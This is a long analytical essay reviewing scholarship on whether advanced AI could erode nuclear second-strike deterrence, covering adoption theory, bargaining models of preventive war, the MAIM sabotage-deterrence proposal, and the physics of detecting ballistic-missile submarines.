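Much of the case that nuclear deterrence will hold relies on countermeasures. A defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys, move its launchers faster and jam an opponent's sensors. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these steps are cheap and do not require AI as good as the attacker's. But they take time, and the defender has to know that it needs them.

He describes the problem as a race between how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage and how quickly threatened states adapt. If they adapt too slowly, "windows of vulnerability" open. The Soviet Union may have been in one from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was slow to correct the weaknesses that let the US Navy track its submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines a wider window, in which the United States had modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, while the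 Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would then have been strongly tempted to strike first.

Some advances would also be hard for a rival to detect. A rival would notice thousands of interceptors being launched or the oceans being filled with sensors, but it might not notice better software for analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals that a state already collects. This is Winter-Levy's most serious concession, because his argument relies on rivals taking countermeasures, and they would not respond to an advance they had not detected. The concession applies mainly to finding weapons, since destroying or blocking them still takes hardware.

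According to the forum essay, the smaller nuclear powers are much more exposed to this danger than China or Russia, because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that fully automated AI research could bring a sudden jump in capability and threaten deterrence in ways nobody can yet foresee. They expect the laws of physics, the difficulty of testing and slow military bureaucracies to keep restraining an attacker, but Winter-Levy says it is impossible to know for how long. They want governments to watch rivals for signs of rapid progress and to start checking their own nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, especially in cyberspace.

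## The view that AI shifts power gradually, through adoption

Winter-Levy and Lalwani count slow military bureaucracies among several restraints on an attacker. Other scholars make this slowness central to their argument. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity, and expect its military effect to depend on who adopts it best. On this view, power could still shift a long way, but over decades, and not always towards the state that invents the best AI.

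Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave an early statement of this view in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank, because it has many uses, such as steering a drone, sorting photographs or helping to plan a battle. He focuses on narrow AI, programs that each do one kind of task, and largely leaves AGI aside.

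### What decides who gains

Horowitz's "adoption capacity theory" holds that a military needs both money and the ability to reorganise before it can benefit from an innovation. The money needed depends partly on the price of each unit and whether the technology is sold commercially. An innovation is hard to absorb if using it well would change what a force thinks its main job is, or which careers lead to the top. High prices keep rich states ahead, but even they can fail to adopt an innovation that requires a large organisational change, and Horowitz thinks this is when the balance of power is most likely to shift.

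His main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it also had the world's best battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. Even after everyone understood the idea, it was hard to copy, and the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

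In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and Horowitz credits Germany's victory in France to its new way of combining them. Weisiger puts more weight on German deception and Allied mistakes, so adoption theory is not the only explanation for the victory.

Horowitz saw the same resistance in the US military. The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. The Navy chose not to develop it into an armed aircraft and instead bought a drone tanker to refuel piloted jets. Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, was easier to introduce because it did not threaten any high-status careers.

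Software that searches satellite images for mobile nuclear missile launchers is much more like Maven than like the X-47B, since it would help existing analysts aim existing missiles. Adoption theory therefore predicts that militaries will adopt such software fairly easily, so the theory is less reassuring about hidden nuclear weapons than about the rest of warfare.

States can also adopt AI too quickly. In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes early "hype periods", when people trust a new application more than they should, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they believe. A system for detecting missile launches would have to be trained largely on simulated attacks, because real ones are so rare. A state that rushed to install it might gain no advantage and could get a false alarm.

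How long an innovator stays ahead depends on how quickly others can copy it. In 2018 Horowitz thought military AI would spread fast if it grew out of commercial products, as railways did in the nineteenth century, and slowly if it needed secret military research, as stealth aircraft did. Software to manage a whole battle has no obvious civilian equivalent, so a lead in it might last.

He also thought that rapid spread could help smaller, wealthy states such as Singapore and Australia. Matan Chorev of RAND, however, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that no emerging power has the chips, capital, talent and energy to develop the most advanced AI, so the gap between emerging and great powers will grow. He also expects the United States and China to struggle to turn AI into geopolitical dominance, because both still depend on other countries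 for resources and markets.

### Spreading a technology through an economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the economic version of the argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a state's rise depends more on how widely a general-purpose technology spreads through its economy than on dominating the newest industries, as a common theory holds. Spreading the technology takes a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised production across many industries. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead.

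Ding and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to armies in *Engines of Power*, a study of electricity. They found that electricity's military effects were broad and slow to arrive, and they argue that such technologies favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

Ding's theory is based on three industrial revolutions, which is a small sample. It explains shifts in economic leadership, which take decades, so it is a better guide to which state will be stronger in 2060 than to whether one state could disarm another in 2035.

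Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, conclude that Washington should not plan around a race to AGI. Researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line would be. Earlier technologies had no finish line either. Volta built a battery in 1799 and Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, yet most homes lacked power outlets until many years later, and no single inventor or company captured the market. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage was in production rather than engines.

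Horowitz and Kahn want the United States to keep pursuing advanced AI while also training officials, modernising government data and buying AI tools at scale. They think it could build the best models and still fall behind countries that use theirs better. They cite industry surveys in which 88% of pilot projects never reached production. China's government wants AI to be widely used across its industries by 2027. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, adds that China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Factory robots are only indirect evidence of how well an army will use AI.

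Part of Horowitz and Kahn's case is out of date. In September 2025 they wrote that leading models' reasoning was still shallow, but fourteen months later a mathematician used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their point about adoption still holds, because armies have to retrain and re-equip to make use of more capable models.

### RAND's four contests

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study published in January 2026, Burdette and colleagues examine how AI might change the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and dispersed command, and cyber offence and defence. They describe their assessment as preliminary.

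They expect quantity to gain most, because AI makes uncrewed weapons cheaper and more capable, a trend already visible in Ukraine. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* gives an example in which 950 simple drones defeat a force of better ones, based on a mathematical model dating from the First World War.

The best-known model of that period is the square law of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. It assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit. A force's strength is then the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force outnumbered three to one can win only if each of its units is more than nine times as effective as an enemy unit. If one advanced aircraft costs as much as ten drones, a side that buys aircraft will be outnumbered ten to one by a side that spends the same amount on drones, and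 it can win only if each aircraft is more than a hundred times as effective as a drone.

The law does not apply if the aircraft can fire from beyond the drones' range, so the larger force does not always win. Burdette and colleagues still expect expensive weapons to have important roles.

They predict that AI will make forces easier to find by quickly combining data from many sensors. But the side that is hiding can also use AI to run elaborate deceptions, and they think this could keep the contest between hiding and finding open if militaries invest in deception. Edward Geist is one of the study's seven authors, so this finding is not independent of his book on deception and nuclear deterrence.

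They think "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and units decide how to achieve it, will remain the best form of command. Headquarters with better data might be tempted to direct everything, but units that waited for instructions would be helpless whenever an enemy jammed their radios.

In cyberspace, attackers have had a structural advantage because defenders cannot check enough code or react fast enough. AI could help with both problems and, in the long term, make military networks harder to break into, although some attacks will always succeed. This conclusion applies less to the years before defenders catch up.

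These results give little support to the idea of a lasting lead. Burdette and colleagues advise the United States to assume its adversaries will adapt, and not to count on an unassailable advantage from being first. The shift towards quantity is also awkward for a military built around small numbers of very expensive weapons. The officers who would have to approve the change often made their careers in the existing force, the same obstacle Horowitz described in the Royal Navy.

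### Advantages that do not last

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, is more worried about AI's ability to find targets. Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, can now track targets that survive by moving, including aircraft carriers, submarines, national leaders and many missiles.

He compares the method to a car insurer's phone app, which records where customers drive, how fast they accelerate and how often they turn left. The insurer uses this data to build a pattern of each customer's life, and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An intelligence agency could combine scraps of data about a missile unit in the same way. But drivers install the app willingly, to get a discount, while a missile crew can leave its phones behind and lay false trails. The analogy therefore explains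 how the method works, but not whether it would succeed against people trying to defeat it.

Bracken agrees with the adoption theorists that no technical advantage lasts very long. Rivals copy it, find something better or develop a countermeasure, so a state gains most from being able to change direction quickly. Even so, he expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous, perhaps unacceptably so.

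A brief advantage can still be enough for a first strike, which is the danger in Winter-Levy's "windows of vulnerability". A state that could track every enemy launcher for six months would gain little in a long economic rivalry, but it would have ample time for a strike that takes an hour.

Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) treats the short period before rivals catch up as an opportunity. The article argues that private firms and academics will use commercial AI to make most of the discoveries, and that the results will spread quickly, including to rivals. It urges Washington to build a "conversion machine", a set of institutions that can spot a breakthrough and turn it into a working capability before others do. If adoption is the slow step, a government that learned to adopt breakthroughs unusually fast could gain a great deal from even a small lead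 in AI.

### If AI removes the bottlenecks

AI might speed up its own adoption. Engineers and managers had to work out how to use electricity in factories, but AI that can do research and planning could do much of this work itself. It could write the software that connects new weapons to old networks, draft doctrine, test it in thousands of simulated battles and help train troops. Carriers and electricity would then be poor guides to how quickly AI will be adopted, because people did all the learning in those cases.

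In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call the broad form of this belief "technological determinism" and say that many heads of AI companies hold it. They disagree with it, though they accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a transformative technology such as electricity can be "normal".

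In their example from medicine, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They add that analysis should start from this delay and then ask whether trials could be faster. The military equivalents of trials are flight tests and exercises, which a frightened government might shorten more readily than a health regulator would shorten a trial.

They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. This result may soon be out of date. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, AI systems are already beginning to generate hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little human help.

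Some bottlenecks would also survive a large increase in available intelligence. AI could greatly speed up drafting doctrine and integrating software, which are mostly intellectual work, but it would not necessarily overcome resistance from people who would lose status. The US Navy already had a working X-47B when it chose the tanker, and better advice might not have changed that decision. A war might overcome such resistance, as might a leader willing to overrule the admirals. A government could also build a new robotic force alongside the old one, although the two would compete for money.

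The comparison with electricity has another weakness, which applies even if AI does not do the adopting. A general-purpose technology can spread slowly and still help produce a weapon that matters immediately. Enriching the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb took enormous amounts of electricity, and the bomb changed how the great powers planned for war within a few years. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AGI was unlikely to arrive as a distinct event like the bomb, or to give one country a lead large enough to lock in before others caught up. He made this judgement briefly, in an article about narrow AI, and did not test it against any particular weapon.

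## The view that fear of a coming shift is the main danger

A government that expects a rival to build a weapon that could disarm it may act before the weapon exists. Some strategists worry about this more than about the weapon itself. They fear preventive war, meaning a war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They also fear what a frightened state might do with its own nuclear forces.

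Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on how fast AI advances than on what leaders believe about it. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, governments must believe this for it to keep the peace. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. Their views on how much the first country to reach AGI would gain affected how seriously they took responses that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. The participants faced no real consequences, so the exercise is only weak evidence of what a president would do.

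### The bargaining model

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) is the classic account of why states still fail to reach one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay, applies its two main explanations to AI. States may hide or exaggerate their strength, and so disagree about who would win. Or they may agree on a fair deal but have no way to make each other keep it. The essay considers this "commitment problem" the greater danger in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

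A simple case shows how the commitment problem can cause a preventive war. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a region. The declining state has a 40% chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 10% chance later. A war settles the dispute for good and costs the declining state 0.1 in every period. That state discounts the future at 0.9, so 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today.

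If the state fights now, it can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a period, which is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 in total. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 today, if its rival hands over the whole prize. Later it could expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so the rival would have no reason to offer it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most about 1, so the state fights.

Both sides would do better with a lasting deal than with war. If the rival gave up 0.35 in every period, the declining state would receive 3.5 in total and the rival would keep 6.5. If the rival would also lose 0.1 a period from war, it could expect only 5 from fighting. But once the rival is stronger, it can stop giving up this share, and the declining state knows this.

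The result depends on the cost of war, because the state fights only if that cost is below 0.3 a period. If the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.35, fighting is worth only 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so the state accepts peace.

The danger also depends on the speed of the shift. If the chance of winning fell by one percentage point per period, the rival could prevent a war by offering about 39% of the prize today and similar shares afterwards. A slow shift of the kind Horowitz and Ding describe would therefore be much less dangerous than a sudden one, even if it were just as large in the end.

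The state can have reason to fight even if it is unsure that the shift is coming. Suppose it will find out in the next period, and its position will again be worth 3 if nothing has changed. It does better to fight now if it puts the chance of the shift above about 26%, even if the rival offers it the whole prize today. A mistaken fear of the shift can therefore cause a war as easily as a correct one.

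### What this means for nuclear-armed states

Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war far above the break-even point, so in the model, nuclear-armed states have good reason to accept decline. They have less reason to refrain from smaller attacks that might escalate. Suppose a nuclear war would cost ten times the value of the prize in every period, and the attack itself costs nothing. The declining state would still attack if it put the risk of nuclear war below 3%, since a 3% risk makes the expected cost 0.3 times the value of the prize, which is the break-even point. Some leaders might believe the risk was that low for a cyberattack on a data centre, though none would for a missile strike on a rival's cities.

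*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives other reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Nor does the United States or China seem likely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the article warns that either country might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

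The model assumes that both sides know their odds of winning, but AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A state may not know that a rival has already broken into its networks, so both could enter a war expecting to win. The model also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, but an attack on data centres might only delay a rival that still has its researchers and can buy more chips.

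It also gives the declining state only two choices, but a real state could use countermeasures or copy the new technology. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because it expects to learn from their work and make better use of it. In that case, attacking American AI companies would damage the research China hoped to copy.

Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. She argues that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, a third contributor, argues that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. The bargaining model supports Kreps's argument for openness, which would reduce disagreement about who is ahead, but weakens her argument for speed, because a rapid shift leaves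 no time to compensate the losing side.

### Fear and the automation of nuclear forces

Fear can make a state more dangerous even if it never attacks anyone. Horowitz (2026) argues that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A government that fears losing its weapons or leaders within minutes has more reason to automate its warning system, let local commanders launch, or fire on warning than one that expects its missiles to survive an attack and can therefore take time to check a warning.

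Horowitz is especially concerned about "automation bias", the excessive trust in machines that he expects during "hype periods". In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported the alarm as a malfunction. An officer who had learned to rely on an AI system might not have done the same. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

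Horowitz thinks his argument could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers, since Russia's conventional forces are weaker than America's. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation tempting too. By contrast, the United States, Britain, France and China have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons.

China fits the theory less well than the others because it accepted a vulnerable force for so long. Its promise may also be a poor guide to what it would do in a crisis. Horowitz offers a second explanation for some of the same behaviour. Autocrats distrust their soldiers, he argues, and may prefer machines that cannot disobey. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies that feel vulnerable, so their choices do not reveal which explanation is right. Horowitz accepts that there is still too little evidence to test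 his argument, and notes that most militaries want to keep firm control of their nuclear weapons.

If he is right, a lead in AI could make the leading country less safe. A rival that believed, rightly or wrongly, that its launchers had become easier to track might keep its missiles ready to launch at the first sign of attack. It could then respond to a false alarm by launching them and destroying the leading country's cities.

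### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will want to attack a rival's AI programme regardless of advice, and they propose turning that impulse into a deterrent. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, each great power would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give a rival total dominance. The sabotage might begin with covert interference in a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. If that failed, it could escalate to strikes on the data centres and power supplies the project needs, as Delaney describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

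Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliation, so the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that leading AI projects are easy targets. Their data centres are too large and hot to hide underground, most companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

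RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some support to the idea that states will drift towards sabotage. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but if they play only once, each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish sabotage later, so the one-round game probably makes it look more attractive than it is.

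Critics doubt that a state could tell when to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. He and two RAND colleagues, Mueller and Iskander Rehman, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with near paranoia. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points to a related difficulty, that an AI project would need security good enough to keep its models from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage it.

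Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to check where advanced chips are and to use AI to help inspect data centres. They are right that MAIM did not create the uncertainty, but a policy of attacking early makes mistakes about a rival's progress more dangerous.

The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, so a project might cross this line gradually, with no obvious moment to respond. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worries instead that the step from recursion to superintelligence might take only days or weeks.

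Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this step takes months or years in most forecasts, and that vague threats can still deter. Their example is the American power grid. US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no state has brought the grid down. The comparison is weak because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a rival might not notice a training run. The grid may also have survived for reasons unrelated to the threat.

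The risk of escalation is the hardest objection to answer. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack would be easier to carry out but might not stop the project, and the victim could retaliate. The threat of attack might also not deter a determined government. Stopping its own project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed first.

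Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop such a government. The threat would force the government to spend money on protection and might push it towards less risky research. If it refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn how far it was willing to go and could then consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what those steps would be, but the obvious possibility is larger attacks, which are what the critics fear.

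In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close. The same disagreement about speed divides the adoption theorists from those who expect a decisive advantage. If the adoption theorists are right, countries following MAIM would threaten war to prevent a decisive advantage that no country was going to gain.

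### Assurance and resilience

The bargaining model suggests two ways to avoid a preventive war without threatening one. The stronger state can make a promise it will be unable to break, or the weaker state can make sure it never becomes too weak.

In the worked case, the declining state would not go to war if it could count on the whole prize today and about 0.22 of it in every later period. The most valuable promise nuclear powers could make would be not to use AI to undermine each other's deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* describes preventive war as especially plausible if states cannot credibly commit not to use AGI for domination. Each side would therefore need some way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

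Rivals could verify a limit on interceptors in orbit far more easily than a limit on software, and Winter-Levy fears that they would not notice advances in software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike that inspectors would have to examine secrets neither side wants to reveal. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognisable.

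Mazarr proposes a different promise, a formal pledge by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that neither country would trust the pledge on its own, so he would support it with better intelligence, steady investment in AI and, above all, resilience. Resilience includes hiding, dispersing and defending data centres so that an attack would achieve little.

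This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying visible and vulnerable. Mazarr's plan also has an internal difficulty, because two states that hide their data centres will know less about each other's progress. He accepts this partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps. If it arrived suddenly, a hidden project would be far more frightening.

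Horowitz suggests more modest agreements. Nuclear states could promise to keep a person in control of every launch decision. They could also make an accident less likely to start a war by sharing information about deployed autonomous weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about naval movements under their Incidents at Sea Agreement. But his own theory implies that the states least sure of their ability to launch a second strike would be the least willing to promise human control.

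Resilience requires much less trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to "ride out" the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They aim to avoid a disaster along the way and keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They took the idea from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

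In the worked case, a rideout strategy would stop the declining state's chance of winning from falling as far as 10%. If the state were confident of keeping that chance at about a third, it would have no reason to fight now, even if it didn't trust its rival's promises. The strategy therefore suits whichever country expects to fall behind, which may not be the United States, and it works only if that country can develop countermeasures in time. In his earlier chapter, Mueller also acknowledges that a state pays most of the cost of defence in advance and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

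## Whether AI can find ballistic-missile submarines

A state can withstand a rival's lead in AI more easily if the rival cannot find its weapons, and most strategists expect ballistic-missile submarines to stay hidden longest. Britain has no other nuclear force, and the United States keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does. The argument that AI could give one state a decisive military advantage therefore depends heavily on whether AI can find these submarines. Most specialists who have studied the physics doubt that it can, though the best-argued forecast also assumes that neither side pulls far ahead in research.

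### How a submarine gives itself away

Seawater absorbs light and radio waves quickly but carries sound a long way, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It does not reveal the hunter, but it works only if the target stands out from the noise of waves, ships and marine life. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, one of the routes from China's coast to the open Pacific. The study estimated that microphones towed behind an American ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at up to 49 kilometres, and that a long array on the seabed would detect a slow one at 5 to 63 kilometres. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly, and the best are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic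 in 2009.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. But the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the power if the sound spreads evenly in all directions. The pulse only has to travel one way to reach the submarine, so the crew can usually hear the sonar long before it detects them, and turn away. Stefanick gives a range of only 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one type of active sonar in the Yellow Sea.

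A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and current instruments can detect this at about 1 kilometre. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so an instrument would have to be 216 times as sensitive to reach the 6 kilometres that some people claim for new quantum sensors. Even that range is very small compared with an ocean, and Stefanick points out that more sensitive instruments are easier to fool with decoys.

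Satellites can cover whole oceans, but they have to detect a submarine either through the water or by its effects on the surface. Synthetic-aperture radar makes detailed images at night and through cloud, but its signal does not penetrate seawater, so it can only pick up the faint pattern that a submarine's wake may leave on the surface. American and Soviet scientists put great effort into this problem, and Chinese researchers now publish on it too. In a 2017 simulation by Liu and Jin, which Stefanick quotes, radar could identify a wake in the right conditions, but the chance fell sharply if the wind was strong or if the submarine was slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are normally both.

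Lidar uses pulses of laser light. Some colours penetrate water, but the light fades very quickly with depth. If the water removed 5% of the light in every metre, for example, about one part in 29,000 would survive the round trip to a submarine 100 metres down, and only about one part in 800 million at 200 metres. Cloud also blocks lidar, and it covers the Taiwan Strait between 50% and nearly 80% of the time.

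### What AI adds

AI could help find submarines by separating faint signals from noise, combining data from many sensors, and steering large numbers of underwater drones. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) finds a real improvement only in the first of these, when AI processes passive sonar, and calls it "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez also examined other technologies, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics.

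Any detector set to miss fewer submarines will also raise more false alarms. Suppose 300 drones each test their recordings for a submarine 1,000 times an hour, or about 7 million times a day in total. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about seven false alarms a day. AI that could reliably tell a submarine from a trawler would reduce that number, or let the navy use a more sensitive setting without getting too many false alarms.

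Better processing increases detection range by less than it increases sensitivity. If sound spreads evenly, a system that can pick out a signal ten times fainter reaches only about 3.2 times as far, and making the submarine ten times quieter cancels the gain. Natural conditions can matter even more. Noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Stefanick adds that published AI methods still perform worse as the signal weakens against the background. They also need training recordings, which a navy can collect constantly in its own waters but not in a rival's.

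Combining sensors could help more, because a weak sonar contact, a mark on a radar image and a magnetic reading might together justify a search that none of them would justify alone. The best methods compare the raw data before deciding whether anything is there. That requires sending a lot of data, but radio barely works underwater, and sound carries little data and takes over a minute to travel 100 kilometres. Tracking also has a mathematical limit. Once false alarms become dense enough, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power, and a superintelligence with the same sensor data would face the same limit.

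The drones themselves may benefit most from AI. A drone far from home has to cope with currents, reefs and fishing nets without an operator, and better software could solve many of these problems. But it would not supply more energy or a better radio link. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) that physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much you can communicate" with a distant drone.

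### A search for one submarine

An example with illustrative inputs shows how many drones a search might need. Suppose a navy lost contact 24 hours ago with a submarine that travels at 5 knots, or 5 nautical miles an hour. The submarine could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of its last known position, a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles. A drone that moves at 3 knots and detects submarines across a strip 2 nautical miles wide sweeps 144 square nautical miles a day. Sweeping an area equal to the circle in one day would take about 314 drones.

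They could still miss the submarine, because it may move into water that a drone has already searched. The usual formula for a random search is P = 1 − exp(−area swept/area searched). When the two areas are equal, the chance of finding the submarine is 63%. To reach 95%, the navy would need about 940 drones, enough to sweep the circle three times in the same day.

| Change to the example | Drones for a 63% chance | Drones for a 95% chance |
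|---|---|---|
| None | 314 | 941 |
| Contact lost 12 hours ago | 79 | 235 |
| Contact lost 72 hours ago | 2,827 | 8,470 |
| Submarine travels at 10 knots | 1,257 | 3,765 |
| Drone detects across 0.5 nautical miles | 1,257 | 3,765 |
| Drone detects across 10 nautical miles | 63 | 188 |

If AI made the drones' sonar ten times better at picking out faint sounds, the strip would widen to about 6.3 nautical miles, and about 99 drones would have a 63% chance of finding the submarine. Starting the search too late could easily cancel out this large reduction in drones, because the area to be searched grows with the square of the time since the last contact.

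The formula treats the circle as fixed, but the circle keeps growing during the search, which halves the effective coverage in the original example. The formula also ignores the submarine's own movement, which brings it within range of more drones and nearly doubles the encounters at these speeds. The two errors roughly cancel. False alarms and decoys would make the real search harder.

### Keeping track of it

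A disarming strike has to destroy every weapon at once, so the attacker must know where all the submarines are at the same moment. A submarine at 5 knots moves 2.5 nautical miles in the half hour a long-range missile may take to arrive. The attacker therefore has to follow each one continuously, and the 3-knot drone in the example would soon fall behind.

Faster drones run out of energy too soon to follow a missile submarine for a whole patrol. Stefanick cites a Chinese design study of a large drone with an improved power source that could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots, which would take about 12 days. A missile submarine can stay out for months, so other drones would have to take over the pursuit, without knowing in advance where the submarine would lead them. Stefanick calculates that if drones can signal to each other at a distance of 10 kilometres, a patrol area of 10 million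 square kilometres would need about 100,000 of them on station, with more in transit or under repair.

He considers this impractical, but the cost might not stop a state with a large AI lead. At an assumed $1 million each, the drones on station would cost $100 billion. Pimpale expects hardware costs to fall tenfold, which would bring that down to $10 billion, an amount a superpower could afford. Secrecy is the bigger problem, because a signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres would probably be loud enough for the submarine's crew to hear.

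An attacker could wait outside a rival's port and follow each submarine as it left, instead of searching the ocean for it. This would take far fewer drones, and it is the most worrying possibility for Britain, which normally has only one missile submarine at sea. But the drones would have to operate in the waters where the defender can most easily look for them.

### The case for transparent oceans

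Pimpale proposes overcoming these difficulties by using satellites and drones together. A large constellation of radar satellites would look for wakes in any weather, lidar satellites would look for submarines lying still, and drones would track whatever the satellites found. He argues that lidar can reach 200 metres, within the normal operating depths of nuclear submarines. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, also expects drone ships, radar satellites and better magnetic sensors to make even quiet submarines harder to hide.

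The 200-metre figure may not apply to satellites. CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection* attributes it to the US Navy's ALMDS programme, which uses a helicopter-mounted laser to find mines. A satellite is hundreds of kilometres higher, so far less of the returning light would reach it.

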